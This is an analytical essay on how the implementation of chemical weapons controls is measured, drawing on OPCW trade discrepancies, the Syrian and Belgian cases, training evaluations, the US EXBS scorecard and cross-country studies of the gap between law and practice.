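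Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let the OPCW visit further sites, interview former weapons experts and copy documents. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), Syria had declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons, but more than 100 others may have been involved. By May 2026, OPCW teams had visited over 20 of these and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported that the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August.

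Syria had a national authority for much of this time, and by early 2026 the authority had sent around 138 monthly reports on the destruction of the weapons. Syria's office counted the same as Switzerland's in the tally of designated authorities.

Assad's government concealed weapons that it had made itself, and no training course for customs officers would have changed that, so this was not a failure of capacity-building. Few states that receive legal help are hiding an arsenal, so Syria is also a poor guide to how often declarations are false. But the case does show that an authority can be active, punctual and in regular contact with The Hague while its declarations are badly wrong, and that inspectors can suspect this for a decade without finding the bombs.

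The period since 2024 is more relevant to assistance, because the government now seems willing but still can't do everything required. According to an OPCW assessment, Syria lacks equipment for reaching sites safely, specialist expertise and trained staff. After a location near Aleppo was reported to the OPCW, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from it, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible. The OPCW's Executive Council nevertheless restored the membership rights that Syria had lost in 2021 (Eyon, 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*). That may have been a sensible way to encourage a cooperative government, but it means that a state's good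 standing in the OPCW doesn't show whether its declaration is complete.

### Trade figures that don't match

For trade, unlike for plants, the OPCW can compare declarations from two governments, the exporting and the importing one. The declarations for 2023 contained 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals between members. Of these, 807 involved quantities above the declaration threshold, and 567 of those 807 (70%) showed a discrepancy. The discrepancies involved 89 states.

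These mismatches have many ordinary explanations that don't involve diverted cargo. Some come from wrong customs codes or from shipments that leave in one year and arrive in the next. Others can come from indirect routes. If a cargo goes from Germany to Kenya through a warehouse in Dubai, the German office may name the United Arab Emirates as the destination while the Kenyan office names Germany as the source. A seller may report the amount on its licence while its customer reports the amount that arrived. Countries can also differ on whether a weak mixture counts as the chemical.

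Rules about small quantities can produce a large mismatch between two countries' reports even when everybody obeys the rules and no chemical is missing. The UK asks its firms for figures on Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals however small the amount. Suppose British firms send 40 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to another country, two tonnes to each of 20 buyers, and that country's law doesn't require firms that import less than five tonnes to report it. The UK would report 40 tonnes and the other country would report none.

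For comparison, states declared 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous group, for 2023, and both the sender and the receiver had notified and declared 28 of them. These transfers are few, and both governments have to notify the OPCW in advance, so each has a reason to get its records right before the shipment. The near-perfect match suggests that poor record-keeping explains much of the 70% rate for the other chemicals. Requiring advance notice for every drum of a common industrial chemical would burden trade heavily, though, and would probably not be worth it.

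So many innocent mismatches would make a real diversion hard to find. Tamarind's missing 15 tonnes would produce one discrepancy among 567. Even if ten of the 567 concealed an illegal sale, officials picking files at random would have to check about 57 for each illegal sale they found. They could do better by starting with large gaps in which the importer reports less than the exporter, since missing goods would produce that kind of gap. The OPCW's published totals don't count these cases separately. The OPCW works with governments to resolve the discrepancies, but its account of them doesn't include how many were resolved or how many led to an investigation.

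That last number would be the valuable one for judging an authority. A country's high discrepancy rate might be due to careless officials there or in its trading partners. But if the authority can explain a mismatch within a month of the OPCW asking, with a copy of the customs entry, it can trace a shipment. If it never replies, it may be unable to.

If neither government knows about a shipment, both report zero and their figures match, so a fall in discrepancies does not necessarily mean better enforcement, either.

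### What one national authority publishes

All these figures come from international sources. The British government's annual report to Parliament is a good national source, because the UK has long experience, a specialised team and a legal duty to publish.

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes the work of the UK's national authority, which is part of the department and deals with about 350 organisations a year. In 2025 the authority sent every declaration on time, and the report's date for the main one, 18 March 2025, matches the OPCW's list. The authority also issued 11 licences to produce, possess or use Schedule 1 chemicals. The UK received five OPCW inspections, three of them at industrial plants, and all five ended without unresolved issues.

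The report also has tables going back to 1997, which are more informative than the text. The number of British organisations declaring the production of ordinary organic chemicals fell from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025, and the number declaring Schedule 3 production fell from 14 to none. The shrinking of British chemical manufacturing probably explains this. But the numbers would also fall if firms had gradually stopped replying, and the published figures can't rule that out.

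The authority is responsible for monitoring compliance with the Act throughout the UK, so it presumably sometimes discovers a firm that should have declared and didn't. The number of such cases could also help show how well the Act is enforced, but the report doesn't give it. The report counts only the OPCW's inspections, not the checks that British officials made themselves. It also leaves out the number of errors they found, warnings they sent, and any penalties or prosecutions.

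Some of this may happen elsewhere in government. Export offences, for example, are largely a matter for customs, and the authority may think another agency should report them. There may also have been nothing to report in 2025. A row of zeros would still be useful, particularly next to the number of checks made, because "no offences found in 60 visits" is much more informative than no mention of offences.

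If the UK leaves these figures out, it would be unreasonable to expect them from a two-person office that has just had its first training course. Starting with the well-resourced members would also be practical, because a small authority could then copy a form that the UK and others had already used, and would feel less singled out.

### A prosecution in Antwerp

Court cases are the most direct evidence that a state enforces its rules, and a Belgian one shows how much can happen outside the OPCW's records. In February 2019 a criminal court in Antwerp convicted three Flemish firms of exporting chemicals to Syria and Lebanon without the required licences between 2014 and 2016. The best known of the chemicals was isopropanol, a solvent used in paint and disinfectant that is also an ingredient of sarin, the nerve agent used at Ghouta. European Union sanctions therefore required a licence to send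 it to Syria in high concentrations.

In April 2018, the Belgian magazine Knack and Syrian Archive, a group that documents the war, made the exports public. Syrian Archive had noticed Belgian isopropanol going to Syria in the United Nations' public trade statistics. Belgian customs had already brought its own case against the firms, and the trial was due to begin the following month. So the state caught the exporters, but only after the chemicals had gone, and outsiders could find the same trade in a free database.

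None of this would have shown up in the figures discussed so far. Isopropanol is not on any of the Convention's three schedules, so Belgium had no duty to include the shipments in its annual trade declaration, and they could not have caused a transfer discrepancy. OPCW inspectors at a Belgian chemical plant would have had no reason to look at them. Belgium was in the group with a complete set of laws in 2025, as were states that have never brought such a case. The firms broke EU sanctions, which also cover chemicals outside the schedules.

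It is to Belgium's credit that its customs service had the records, legal powers and persistence to get a conviction in this case. But the exports went on for more than two years, despite a rule aimed at a country where chemical attacks were in the news. Nobody knows how many exporters in other countries did the same thing and were never caught. A ranking that counted convictions against a country would put Belgium below a neighbour that had never looked for violations.

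### Why counts of violations mislead

Such a table is hard to interpret because the number of cases found depends on the detection rate as well as the number of violations. Suppose ten illegal shipments pass through a country each year. An authority with a 40% detection rate will find about four of them. With a 2% rate, it will find 0.2 on average, so it will find none in most years.

If each of the year's ten shipments has an independent 2% chance of being caught, the chance that none is caught is 0.98^10, or about 82%.

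| Actual violations in a year | Detection rate | Expected number found | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 10 | 40% | 4 | Less than 1% |
| 200 | 2% | 4 | 2% |

The first two rows look the same in most years, although one country has honest traders and the other has smuggling that it can't see. Waiting doesn't help much, because the weak authority in the second row would have a 36% chance of reporting no cases for five years in a row. The last two rows also look alike, with about four cases each, but one country is catching a large part of a small problem while the other is missing nearly all of a big one.

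Authorities know more than the total number of cases they found. They also know which tips they received, how they found each case, and how long the offender had been trading. These details are worth publishing because they help show how well an authority detects violations. If it discovers most of its cases by accident or from foreign newspapers, its detection rate is probably low. But the states of most concern here report no cases, so this inference isn't possible for them. Only a seeded test would give the missing denominator.

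The ambiguity causes the most trouble just after a country receives help. Suppose training and better customs software raise the detection rate in Tamarind's country from 2% to 40% while the number of illegal shipments stays at ten a year. Recorded violations rise from almost none to about four a year. To a minister or donor reading the annual figures, smuggling would seem to have broken out soon after the money arrived. If traders then notice that they are likely to be caught and the ten shipments fall to two, the authority will find fewer than one a year, and its record will look much as it did before the help.

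## Evaluations of assistance programmes: trainee surveys and donor scorecards

A rise in recorded violations can mean either more smuggling or better policing, so the organisations that pay for training often look for evidence more directly tied to the training. They count who attended, ask trainees what they thought of it, and sometimes hire outsiders to grade a country's controls. In 2024 the OPCW ran 97 capacity-building activities for 2,765 experts, about 29 per activity. These attendance figures measure output and don't show whether the participants learned anything.

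### Four levels of evidence about training

In 1959 Donald Kirkpatrick, an American professor who worked on manager training, proposed sorting evidence about a course into four levels. Trainers in many fields still use them.

| Level | What an evaluator wants to know | Example from Tamarind's port |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Did the trainees like the course and find it relevant? | A customs officer rates the course "excellent" |
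| Learning | What do they know or can they do now? | In a test, the officer picks thiodiglycol out of a list of solvents |
| Behaviour | Do they work differently afterwards? | The officer starts checking drums of solvent against import reports |
| Results | Has the thing the course was meant to improve changed? | Customs stops more of the undeclared shipments |

An officer may pass the training test and then go back to a port where the manager mainly wants containers moved quickly. Evidence about behaviour and results is much harder to collect, because someone has to return months later to observe them.

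The OPCW's *Progress Made and Review of the Status of Implementation of Article XI* (2025) covers courses under the part of the Convention that promotes peaceful chemistry. Trainees typically rate six items on a questionnaire from "nil" to "excellent": whether the course met their expectations, the presentations, the content, the administrative arrangements, the coverage and the knowledge they acquired. Trainees estimate their own knowledge, so that item counts as a reaction to the course, not as evidence of learning. The OPCW used the same form for a November 2024 course for chemists in laboratories that support customs services, one of the courses most relevant to enforcement.

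The OPCW does better on its analytical chemistry courses, where trainees take theoretical and practical tests during the course or at the end. That is real evidence of learning. It would be stronger with a test on the first day, since many of the trainees are already chemists and some could presumably have passed before they arrived. (The OPCW's proficiency tests are a stricter check, but of laboratories rather than courses.)

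Lecturers and industrial-site supervisors also assess participants in the Associate Programme, a two-month course for chemists and chemical engineers. The OPCW then follows the participants' careers and notes that several have joined its own staff. Such a move is good for the trainee, but a two-person national authority would lose half its expertise.

### The OPCW's impact survey

In 2025 the OPCW sent an online questionnaire to national authorities and to everyone who had taken part in its chemical safety and security programme between 2022 and 2024.

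| Who answered | Subject of the question | Main answers | Opinion or conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | Overall experience | Excellent 76%, good 18%, needs improvement 6% | Opinion |
| Trainees | Improvement in their understanding | Very significant 48%, significant 42%, moderate 7% | Opinion |
| Trainees | Relevance to their job | Very significant 61%, significant 34%, moderate 4% | Opinion |
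| Trainees | Whether the teaching methods worked | Yes 98% | Opinion |
| Trainees | Whether they had shared what they learned at work | Yes 96% | Conduct |
| Trainees | Whether they would attend again | Yes 98% | Opinion |
| Authorities | Overall assessment | Excellent 45%, good 50%, needs improvement 5% | Opinion |
| Authorities | Whether the programme reflected national priorities | Yes 77%, partially 23% | Opinion |
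| Authorities | Whether they gave support such as briefings to maximise the benefits | Yes 75%, no 14%, not sure 11% | Conduct |
| Authorities | Whether it had helped national capabilities or implementation | Yes 86%, no 2%, not sure 11% | Opinion |
| Authorities | Whether follow-up work was under way or planned | Yes 68%, no 23%, not sure 9% | Conduct or plans |

Only three of the eleven questions are about what anyone did later, and none of those three is about enforcement. "Sharing knowledge" could mean a formal seminar for the whole customs service or a conversation over lunch. The question about national capabilities is the only one at Kirkpatrick's results level, and respondents can answer it with an opinion and no example. An authority that wants more places on future courses also has little reason to answer no.

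The OPCW gives neither the number of replies nor the response rate. If each authority answered every question, the smallest number of authorities that would produce all the published percentages is 44, and the next smallest is 88. With 44 replies, 38 authorities thought the programme had helped, one thought it hadn't, and five weren't sure. Those 38 would be 86% of the authorities that replied, but only about a fifth of the OPCW's members.

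The response rate matters just as much in trainee surveys. Suppose a programme trained 300 people, 90 replied, and 86 of those had shared what they learned. The headline figure would be 96%. The true figure for all 300 could be as low as 29%, if nobody else had shared anything, or as high as 99%, if everyone else had. People who found a course useful are probably more likely to answer the survey, so the true figure is likely to be below 96%.

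The survey answers support the conclusion that those who replied valued the courses and thought they had learned from them, but not the OPCW's stronger conclusion that the programme significantly enhanced participants' capabilities. The answers are still useful for designing courses. Of the suggestions for improvement, 36% were for more practical work and field visits, which the OPCW says it is considering. The OPCW was also right to ask the authorities separately, since they were far less likely than the trainees to rate the programme "excellent". But much of the programme covers subjects like explosion protection and laboratory safety, so even a perfect survey would reveal little about whether customs could catch Tamarind.

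### The American scorecard

The US State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security (EXBS) programme helps other governments write export control laws, license exports, train border officers and investigators, and buy inspection equipment. The State Department had contractors assess each country's whole system using a standard set of questions, rather than relying on trainees' opinions. The scorecard covered licensing of weapons and of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), the ability to enforce the rules, and relations between government and industry. It was also meant to show whether the country was committed to building an effective system.

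The main measure of success in the White House's *Export Control Assistance*, a 2004 review with later updates, was the number of countries that "graduated", meaning that they met international standards and stopped receiving help. The reviewers rated the programme "Effective", with full marks for design, planning and management and 80% for results. They treated faster delivery of training and equipment as a second outcome, although delivery is an output. According to a later update, the programme had stopped tracking delivery times.

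Graduation is a better measure than attendance because it depends on the state of the country's controls. But the twelve graduates named in the update are the same twelve countries that joined the European Union in 2004 and 2007. EU members have to apply common rules on dual-use exports, so these countries had a powerful reason to reform even without American help. The help may have made the new controls work sooner or better, but the count of graduates can't show this because no country outside that group had graduated.

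The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, was much less impressed than the White House. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2007) examined American help to seven countries in which the network of A.Q. Khan, the former head of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, had reportedly operated. EXBS had assisted six of them, but the contractors had assessed only Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Across the whole programme, the State Department had received assessments for 34 of the 56 countries it helped between 2003 and 2006. (In its summary, GAO wrote that about 60% of countries had *not* been assessed, but 34 is about 60% of 56, so the summary seems to have the figure backwards.)

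State Department officials told GAO that none of the assessments that did exist contained baseline data, meaning measurements of each country's starting point. For Turkey and the Emirates, the contractor had supplied its results without the underlying data because the contract didn't require it. The White House reviewers, by contrast, had cited a 2003 assessment by the University of Georgia as the programme's baseline. Both accounts could be accurate if the State Department had the university's conclusions but not the underlying scores. Elsewhere the reviewers also called the first three graduations a "baseline", but this starting count of successes doesn't measure where any country began.

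GAO's most important criticism was that the scorecards described a country's export controls and weaknesses, but not how far American training had helped to correct those weaknesses. Even a complete set of scorecards would have had this problem. A country could score well because it had learned a lot from EXBS or because it had needed very little help.

The US government also had trouble measuring results at home. GAO found that the Departments of Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury could not readily identify which of their enforcement actions involved nuclear proliferation. This would make it hard for the United States, as a donor, to ask its partners for better figures.

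### Whether the programme still runs

EXBS was still operating in 2026. The State Department's internal watchdog, the OIG, describes it running a border security programme from the US embassy in Mexico City, with figures from January 2026. OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, a record of budget decisions, lists about $55 million for EXBS from funds available in 2025 and 2026, up from $41 million in the previous version. The same budget account also pays for newer work, including $13 million for an "Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Initiative" under a 2026 spending agreement published by the Senate Appropriations Committee.

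The programme has continued to look for better measures, and asked six students at American University (2024) to identify practices and metrics for improving border security in its partner countries. The State Department OIG had earlier recommended a simpler check, that the programme's advisers monitor what happens to donated equipment, and has since marked the recommendation as implemented. If a scanner is still in its box two years after delivery, that is good evidence that behaviour at the port hasn't changed. Daily use is weaker evidence that smugglers are being caught, but it does show how people at the port behave.

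### Crediting a change to assistance

To credit a change to assistance, an evaluator needs to know how things stood before the help arrived and what would have happened without it. Suppose officials in Tamarind's country compared 20% of import reports with customs entries before receiving help, and 50% after two years of it. Suppose also that a similar neighbour that received no help went from 20% to 40% over the same two years because it bought the same customs software as Tamarind's country. Then 20 of the 30 percentage points gained in Tamarind's country would probably have come anyway, and the best estimate of the help's effect is 10 points.

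That estimate assumes the neighbour is a fair comparison, and real countries often aren't. Governments that ask for help may have an energetic minister who would have improved things anyway, or they may be in unusually bad shape. Countries that nobody has helped are also hard to find. In the year to August 2025, the OPCW drew participants from 122 of its 193 members to courses under this one part of the Convention. Between 2003 and 2006, three American programmes gave export control assistance to 66 countries, some of which received it from more than one programme.

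State and Energy Department officials told GAO that they could not systematically establish that their assistance had caused improvements, because sovereign governments pass the laws and can have other reasons for doing so. The officials pointed to changes that followed the assistance, such as Pakistan's passage of an export control law in 2004 and expansion of its control lists in 2006. But Pakistan was also under heavy pressure after the exposure of the Khan network, so the order of events is weak evidence that the training led to these changes.

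South Korea is a more persuasive case. Energy Department officials said South Korea had reported that their training led to several high-level investigations of illegal transfers. This was South Korea's own account, and the officials had an interest in repeating it, but the claim is about enforcement and can be checked. If the case files showed that an officer had recognised a controlled part because of the course, that would be decent evidence that the training led to that investigation, even without a comparison country.

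### What the programmes can say in reply

People who run these programmes can fairly object that good evaluations cost money that could pay for more training. The three American programmes spent $234 million over four years, or roughly $900,000 per country per year. If a proper field assessment cost $100,000, doing one in each country every year would take about a ninth of the budget. For a one-week OPCW course with 25 trainees, tracking them all for two years could well cost more than the course.

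This is a good argument against evaluating everything, but a weaker one against collecting baselines. The Energy Department ran a smaller export control programme alongside EXBS, spending nearly $2 million in the seven countries GAO examined, compared with about $7 million for EXBS in six of them. Yet it wrote assessments with baseline data for the countries it helped and generally updated them each year. GAO didn't judge the quality of those assessments, but they show that a modest programme could afford to record where each country began.

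Small samples are a harder problem. Suppose ten assisted states and ten similar unassisted ones are followed for five years, and four of the assisted states prosecute a trafficker compared with two of the others. Even if the assistance did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the assisted states' favour about 31% of the time. Better analysis can't solve this, but measuring things that happen often, such as the share of import reports that officials check, would help more than waiting for prosecutions.

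Host governments also have to agree to any evaluation, and some are wary. One country accepted American help only on condition that no US agency publicly mention its participation. GAO's auditors didn't visit any of the seven countries, because the State Department cited sensitive diplomatic discussions there. A programme that insisted on publishing every country's weaknesses would probably lose some of the partners that most need help, and smugglers might use the results.

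So it is reasonable for many country scores to stay confidential. But consent doesn't explain why the OPCW left out the number of replies to its survey, or why the State Department's contract didn't ask for the data behind the scores. Reporting that number or requesting that data would not have required a government to reveal anything in public.

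## Cross-country studies of the gap between law and practice

One way around the problem of small samples is to compare many countries at once. Researchers have done this for business rules, export controls and Resolution 1540, and others have tried to explain why a government would adopt a rule and then not apply it. The reason matters to anyone giving assistance, because training will do much less for a government that passed a law mainly for show than for one that wants to enforce it but doesn't know how.

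### Laws adopted for show

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many organisations set up formal structures because the society around them expects it. These structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. To protect that legitimacy, the organisations reduce internal control, and the formal structure becomes separate from what people do each day. Sociologists call this separation "decoupling".

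In Tamarind's country, the minister who set up the national authority can point to it when dealing with donors. Auditing ten importers might reveal that the authority can't trace a shipment, so the minister has a reason not to order an audit. Decoupling would therefore help explain why figures on checks are so much rarer than figures on laws.

In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) applied the idea to poor countries and their donors. They use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for a government copying the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere, which hides the fact that its own don't. Donors unintentionally encourage this because they reward governments for adopting best practice and seldom check whether anyone follows it. The new institution then gets more work than it can handle, which Pritchett and his coauthors call "premature load bearing".

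Mozambique reformed its public finances after its civil war. It ranked above every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on a donor scorecard, but it averaged a B on the indicators about laws and formal systems and a C on those about what officials did. Officials complained that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed. In the Solomon Islands, an aid mission helped build a modern courthouse that was used twice in its first year, although 800 cases were waiting to be heard.

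A gap of one letter grade is fairly small, and the three authors chose their cases from countries they knew well, so these examples can't show how common mimicry is. To find out, they used ratings of how well governments carry out their policies. On a scale where Somalia scores 1 and Singapore 10, Myanmar scored 2.5 in 2008, sixty years after independence. If it started from 1, it had gained 0.025 points a year. At that pace it would need another 300 years to reach Singapore's level. The fifteen weakest countries would need 672 years on average.

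These figures are too rough to use as forecasts, since Côte d'Ivoire would need 164 years on one rating and 600 on another, and Haiti between 583 and 4,080. But the ratings do suggest that weak administrations usually improve very slowly, even though the calculation overstates how much the countries have improved by assuming that they had no capability at independence.

This less clearly applies to a national authority. Pritchett and colleagues describe failures in work that takes thousands or millions of separate transactions, such as teaching children or paying suppliers. Two officials comparing a few hundred import reports with customs entries have a much smaller job. Searching containers at a busy port is closer to the work Pritchett and colleagues describe.

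Similar laws in many countries are not by themselves a sign of mimicry. Boxenbaum writes in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that many scholars of organisations treated similarity as the cause of an idea's spread, while later work treats it as a possible result. The OPCW gives legislators in every country the same checklist, so we would expect their statutes to look alike even if every government was sincere.

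### Whether governments can't enforce or won't

Lawyers who study treaties have often taken a kinder view of governments. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that states seldom break treaties on purpose, and more often do so because the wording is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to do what they promised, or the change takes time. They admitted that nobody can verify how well states comply in general, and treated states' willingness to comply as a working assumption.

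Capacity matters most when a treaty is meant to change what private people do. Any government can refrain from testing a nuclear bomb in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur emissions it needs a law, detailed regulations, and officials who can make power stations obey them. Chayes and Chayes accept that a state may count as "in compliance" once it has taken the formal steps, but they treat building a working regulator as a separate task, which even rich Western states have found difficult.

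They cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Four years after it was signed, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of these chemicals. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries, which were largely unable to report without technical help. This is good evidence for the capacity explanation, because a government gains little by hiding such figures.

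Their example from export controls is weaker because they presume the will to enforce, which is the point in dispute. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where, they write, the will and ability to control such exports were "presumably at their highest". But exporters had money to make, and some officials may have thought the sales acceptable.

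Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that high compliance may only mean that states sign undemanding treaties. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes after a 75% cut in rehearsals, but doesn't notice that they now play easier music. They also doubt that the Montreal Protocol demanded much, since most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified it. Both sides could be right about that treaty, because its members may have found the cuts easy but lacked the staff to fill in the forms.

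They support the argument with a model of two countries that each charge 100% tariffs and would each gain by cheating on a deal to lower them. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if each side expects two periods of retaliation for cheating. Even a threat of permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37%. The exact numbers depend on their assumptions, but the more a treaty requires of states, the more enforcement it needs.

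By this reasoning, the seven initial measures are the easy part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, because they take some parliamentary time and offend almost nobody. Prosecuting a well-connected importer is much harder, so a government's good record on the initial measures is a poor predictor of whether it will prosecute one.

Downs and colleagues also describe cases in which a lack of capacity can't be the main problem. Rich countries were often the worst violators of international fishing limits, although they could have afforded to monitor their catches. They saw little point in restraining their own fishermen while other countries' boats ignored the rules. Leaders may also gain more from letting a domestic industry break a trade rule than they lose from any likely punishment. Downs and colleagues treat this as a problem of political capacity and think technical assistance is unlikely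 to fix it.

The two schools' disagreement about oil tankers is useful for choosing measures. From 1954 to 1978, states tried to limit how much oil tankers discharged at sea, but discharges were at least three times the legal limit. States then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance was almost perfect. Downs and colleagues credit the penalty, because ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. But checking a ship's tanks was also far easier than checking its discharges in the open ocean. The penalty and the ease of checking changed at the same time, so the case can't show which mattered more.

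It does show that a formal requirement can change conduct when the required equipment produces the result by itself. A tanker with separate ballast tanks produces less oily water even if its captain doesn't care about pollution, whereas a chemical weapons statute has no effect at a port unless an official applies it.

### What the law requires and what firms report

The most direct comparison of law with practice comes from business regulation, where the World Bank collected data on both. Its *Doing Business* reports estimated the time and cost of following the law in tasks such as getting a construction permit or trading across borders. According to LIRNEasia's research summary *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (2015), the reports covered 189 countries and relied mainly on lawyers, judges and notaries. The Bank's Enterprise Surveys asked firms about their own experience.

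*Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010) compared legal measures in Africa with what firms reported and found them "virtually uncorrelated". The gap was larger where the formal rules were more burdensome. Firms often avoided the official process, but they still paid to do so. Firms found officials more consistent where institutions were more capable.

Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, extended the comparison to developing countries more widely. Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, in *Doing business in a deals world*, cite it as having shown that the *Doing Business* reports don't give an accurate picture of a country's business environment. (Pritchett is an author of all of these studies as well as *Looking Like a State*, so they are not entirely independent of one another.)

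Suppose the law in Tamarind's country allows 30 days for an import licence, and five firms report waiting 2, 5, 10, 45 and 90 days. None of them waited close to 30 days, but their average is almost exactly 30, so the law might look like a good description of practice. The firm that waited two days may know the minister or have paid someone.

The main lesson for chemical controls is that strict rules can make enforcement worse. If a country copies the most demanding licensing law it can find but its licensing office is too small to run it, officials might end up selling exemptions. Drafters who want to score well on a count of provisions have no reason to consider this risk.

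The method has limits. Firms can report how long a permit took because most have nothing to hide, but Tamarind would not tell a surveyor about its secret sale. A short wait is also ambiguous, because the office may be efficient or may approve everything. A similar survey for chemical weapons controls would have to ask honest importers about things they could see, such as whether an official had ever visited or queried a report. It would be cheap compared with an inspection and wouldn't depend on the authority's own account.

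### Who adopts Resolution 1540 measures

Statistical work on weapons controls has mostly measured rules. The largest study here is *Has UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Strengthened the International Nonproliferation Regime?* (2019), a doctoral dissertation at George Mason University. It covers all UN members from 2006 to 2015 and finds that states had implemented fewer than half of their obligations. Implementation was higher in states with more economic capacity, more foreign aid, more political will and stronger security interests, among other traits. These findings give some support to both sides of the debate about capacity and will.

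The correlation with foreign aid could mean that aid helps governments pass laws. It may also arise because donors prefer governments that are already passing them.

The dissertation concludes that the world is safer than in 2004, because the states that matter most for proliferation had a higher percentage of the relevant measures in place than states in general. This goes too far, because the underlying data record measures that states have shown the 1540 Committee, and the results don't count smuggling attempts or the share that officials stopped. States with nuclear materials or large ports also had more reason to have such laws before 2004.

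In *Keeping Up with the Neighbors*, a paper for the US Air War College, Conroy (2016) tested whether countries that respect the rule of law score higher on nuclear security. Conroy used two scores from 0 to 100 for 180 states: a nuclear security index from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the part of that index about Resolution 1540. Conroy measured the rule of law by the share of a country's money that people hold in forms such as savings deposits, on the theory that they keep cash where they don't trust the courts.

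Moving from none of this money to all of it was associated with a score 13.1 points higher on the full index, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference on the 1540 score was only 4.4 points, which chance could easily explain. But the range of uncertainty around the 4.4 runs from −7.5 to 16.4, which includes 13.1, so the two effects could be the same size. The results therefore do not establish that lawful countries behave well without bothering about the 1540 paperwork, which is roughly how Conroy reads them.

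Conroy's other main finding is that countries resemble their neighbours. The average score of a country's region was a very strong predictor of the country's own score, with a coefficient close to one on both scores. However, that average seems to include the country itself. Predicting any set of scores from such averages alone gives a coefficient of exactly one, even if governments ignore their neighbours, and adding other variables changes it only a little. So the result shows that regions differ, but not that governments copy one another.

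Conroy openly treats legislation as evidence of implementation, despite earlier scholars' warnings that reading a country's laws isn't enough to judge compliance. This measure covers only part of what Resolution 1540 requires, since states must enforce laws as well as adopt them.

Pryor (2016), in *Beyond Economics and Security*, examines how export controls are applied in practice by comparing exports of sensitive technology to China from the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. All three are rich allies with experienced officials and broadly the same control lists, yet Pryor finds that they apply the controls differently, even to the same technologies. Differences in capacity are unlikely to explain much of this, so Pryor looks at trade interests, the role of defence ministries and the kind of threat each technology poses.

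The same dissertation describes how far practice diverged after one agreement. In 2013, 41 states unanimously agreed to control exports of certain surveillance systems. The European Union applied the controls in 2014. The United States, which had also agreed, asked for public comments, met fierce opposition from technology companies, and in 2016 said it would propose removing the controls.

| Study | Coverage | Outcome measured | Law or practice |
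|---|---|---|---|
| Hallward-Driemeier and colleagues | Firms in Africa | Legal requirements and firms' reports | Both |
| Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett | Firms in developing countries | Legal requirements and firms' reports | Both |
| *Has UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Strengthened the International Nonproliferation Regime?* | All UN members, 2006–2015 | Recorded 1540 measures | Mostly law |
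| Conroy | 180 states, 2012 and 2014 | Nuclear security index and 1540 score | Mostly law |
| Pryor | Three allies, from the late 1990s | Controlled exports to China | Practice |

Only the last of these studies concerns how states apply weapons-related controls, and it covers three countries that need no assistance. Pryor notes that many researchers have complained about the lack of comparative data even for the most advanced exporters. The trade that officials allow also reflects only one part of enforcement. Pryor's figures can show that Japan is stricter than Britain about a certain machine, but they do not measure how often either country catches exporters who never apply for a licence.

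### What happens when the count becomes a target

Published ratings can change what governments do. The American political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons studied the US State Department's yearly report on human trafficking, which grades countries on their efforts against it. In *Politics by Number* (2015), they found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report included them, and when it put them on a watch list. But the outcome they measured was a new criminal law, so the finding does not show whether the police then arrested more traffickers.

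In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target.

Suppose that 50 out of 100 countries have passed a chemical weapons law because they wanted one, and 40 of them enforce it. Having the law is then a good sign of enforcement, since 80% of the countries with it enforce it. An international body then starts publishing a list of countries that have the law. Another 40 countries pass it to get on the list, and four of them enforce it. The number of countries with the law has risen by 80%, but the number enforcing it has risen by only 10%, and only 49% of the countries with the law now enforce it. The list has still done some good, because four more countries enforce the law. But anyone who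 assumed that 80% of the new laws were enforced would expect 32 more enforcers instead of four, and would badly overestimate the improvement.

*Doing Business* went further because it ranked countries, and governments competed to rise in the ranking. Kar and colleagues mention that a controversy over Chile's position led the World Bank to commission an outside audit in 2018. The Bank ended the reports in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for several countries, and by then the people producing the ranking were under pressure as well as the governments in it.

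The OPCW's count has probably suffered much less. The OPCW names the states in each group but doesn't rank them, and the total has grown so slowly that the pressure can't be very strong. Perhaps 23 to 36 of the 130 states with a full set of laws have joined that group since 2013. Even if all of their laws were passed only for show, those states would make up 18% to 28% of the total. Before 2013, members counted laws under older criteria, so some earlier laws may also have been passed for show. The risk would grow if donors tied money to the count.

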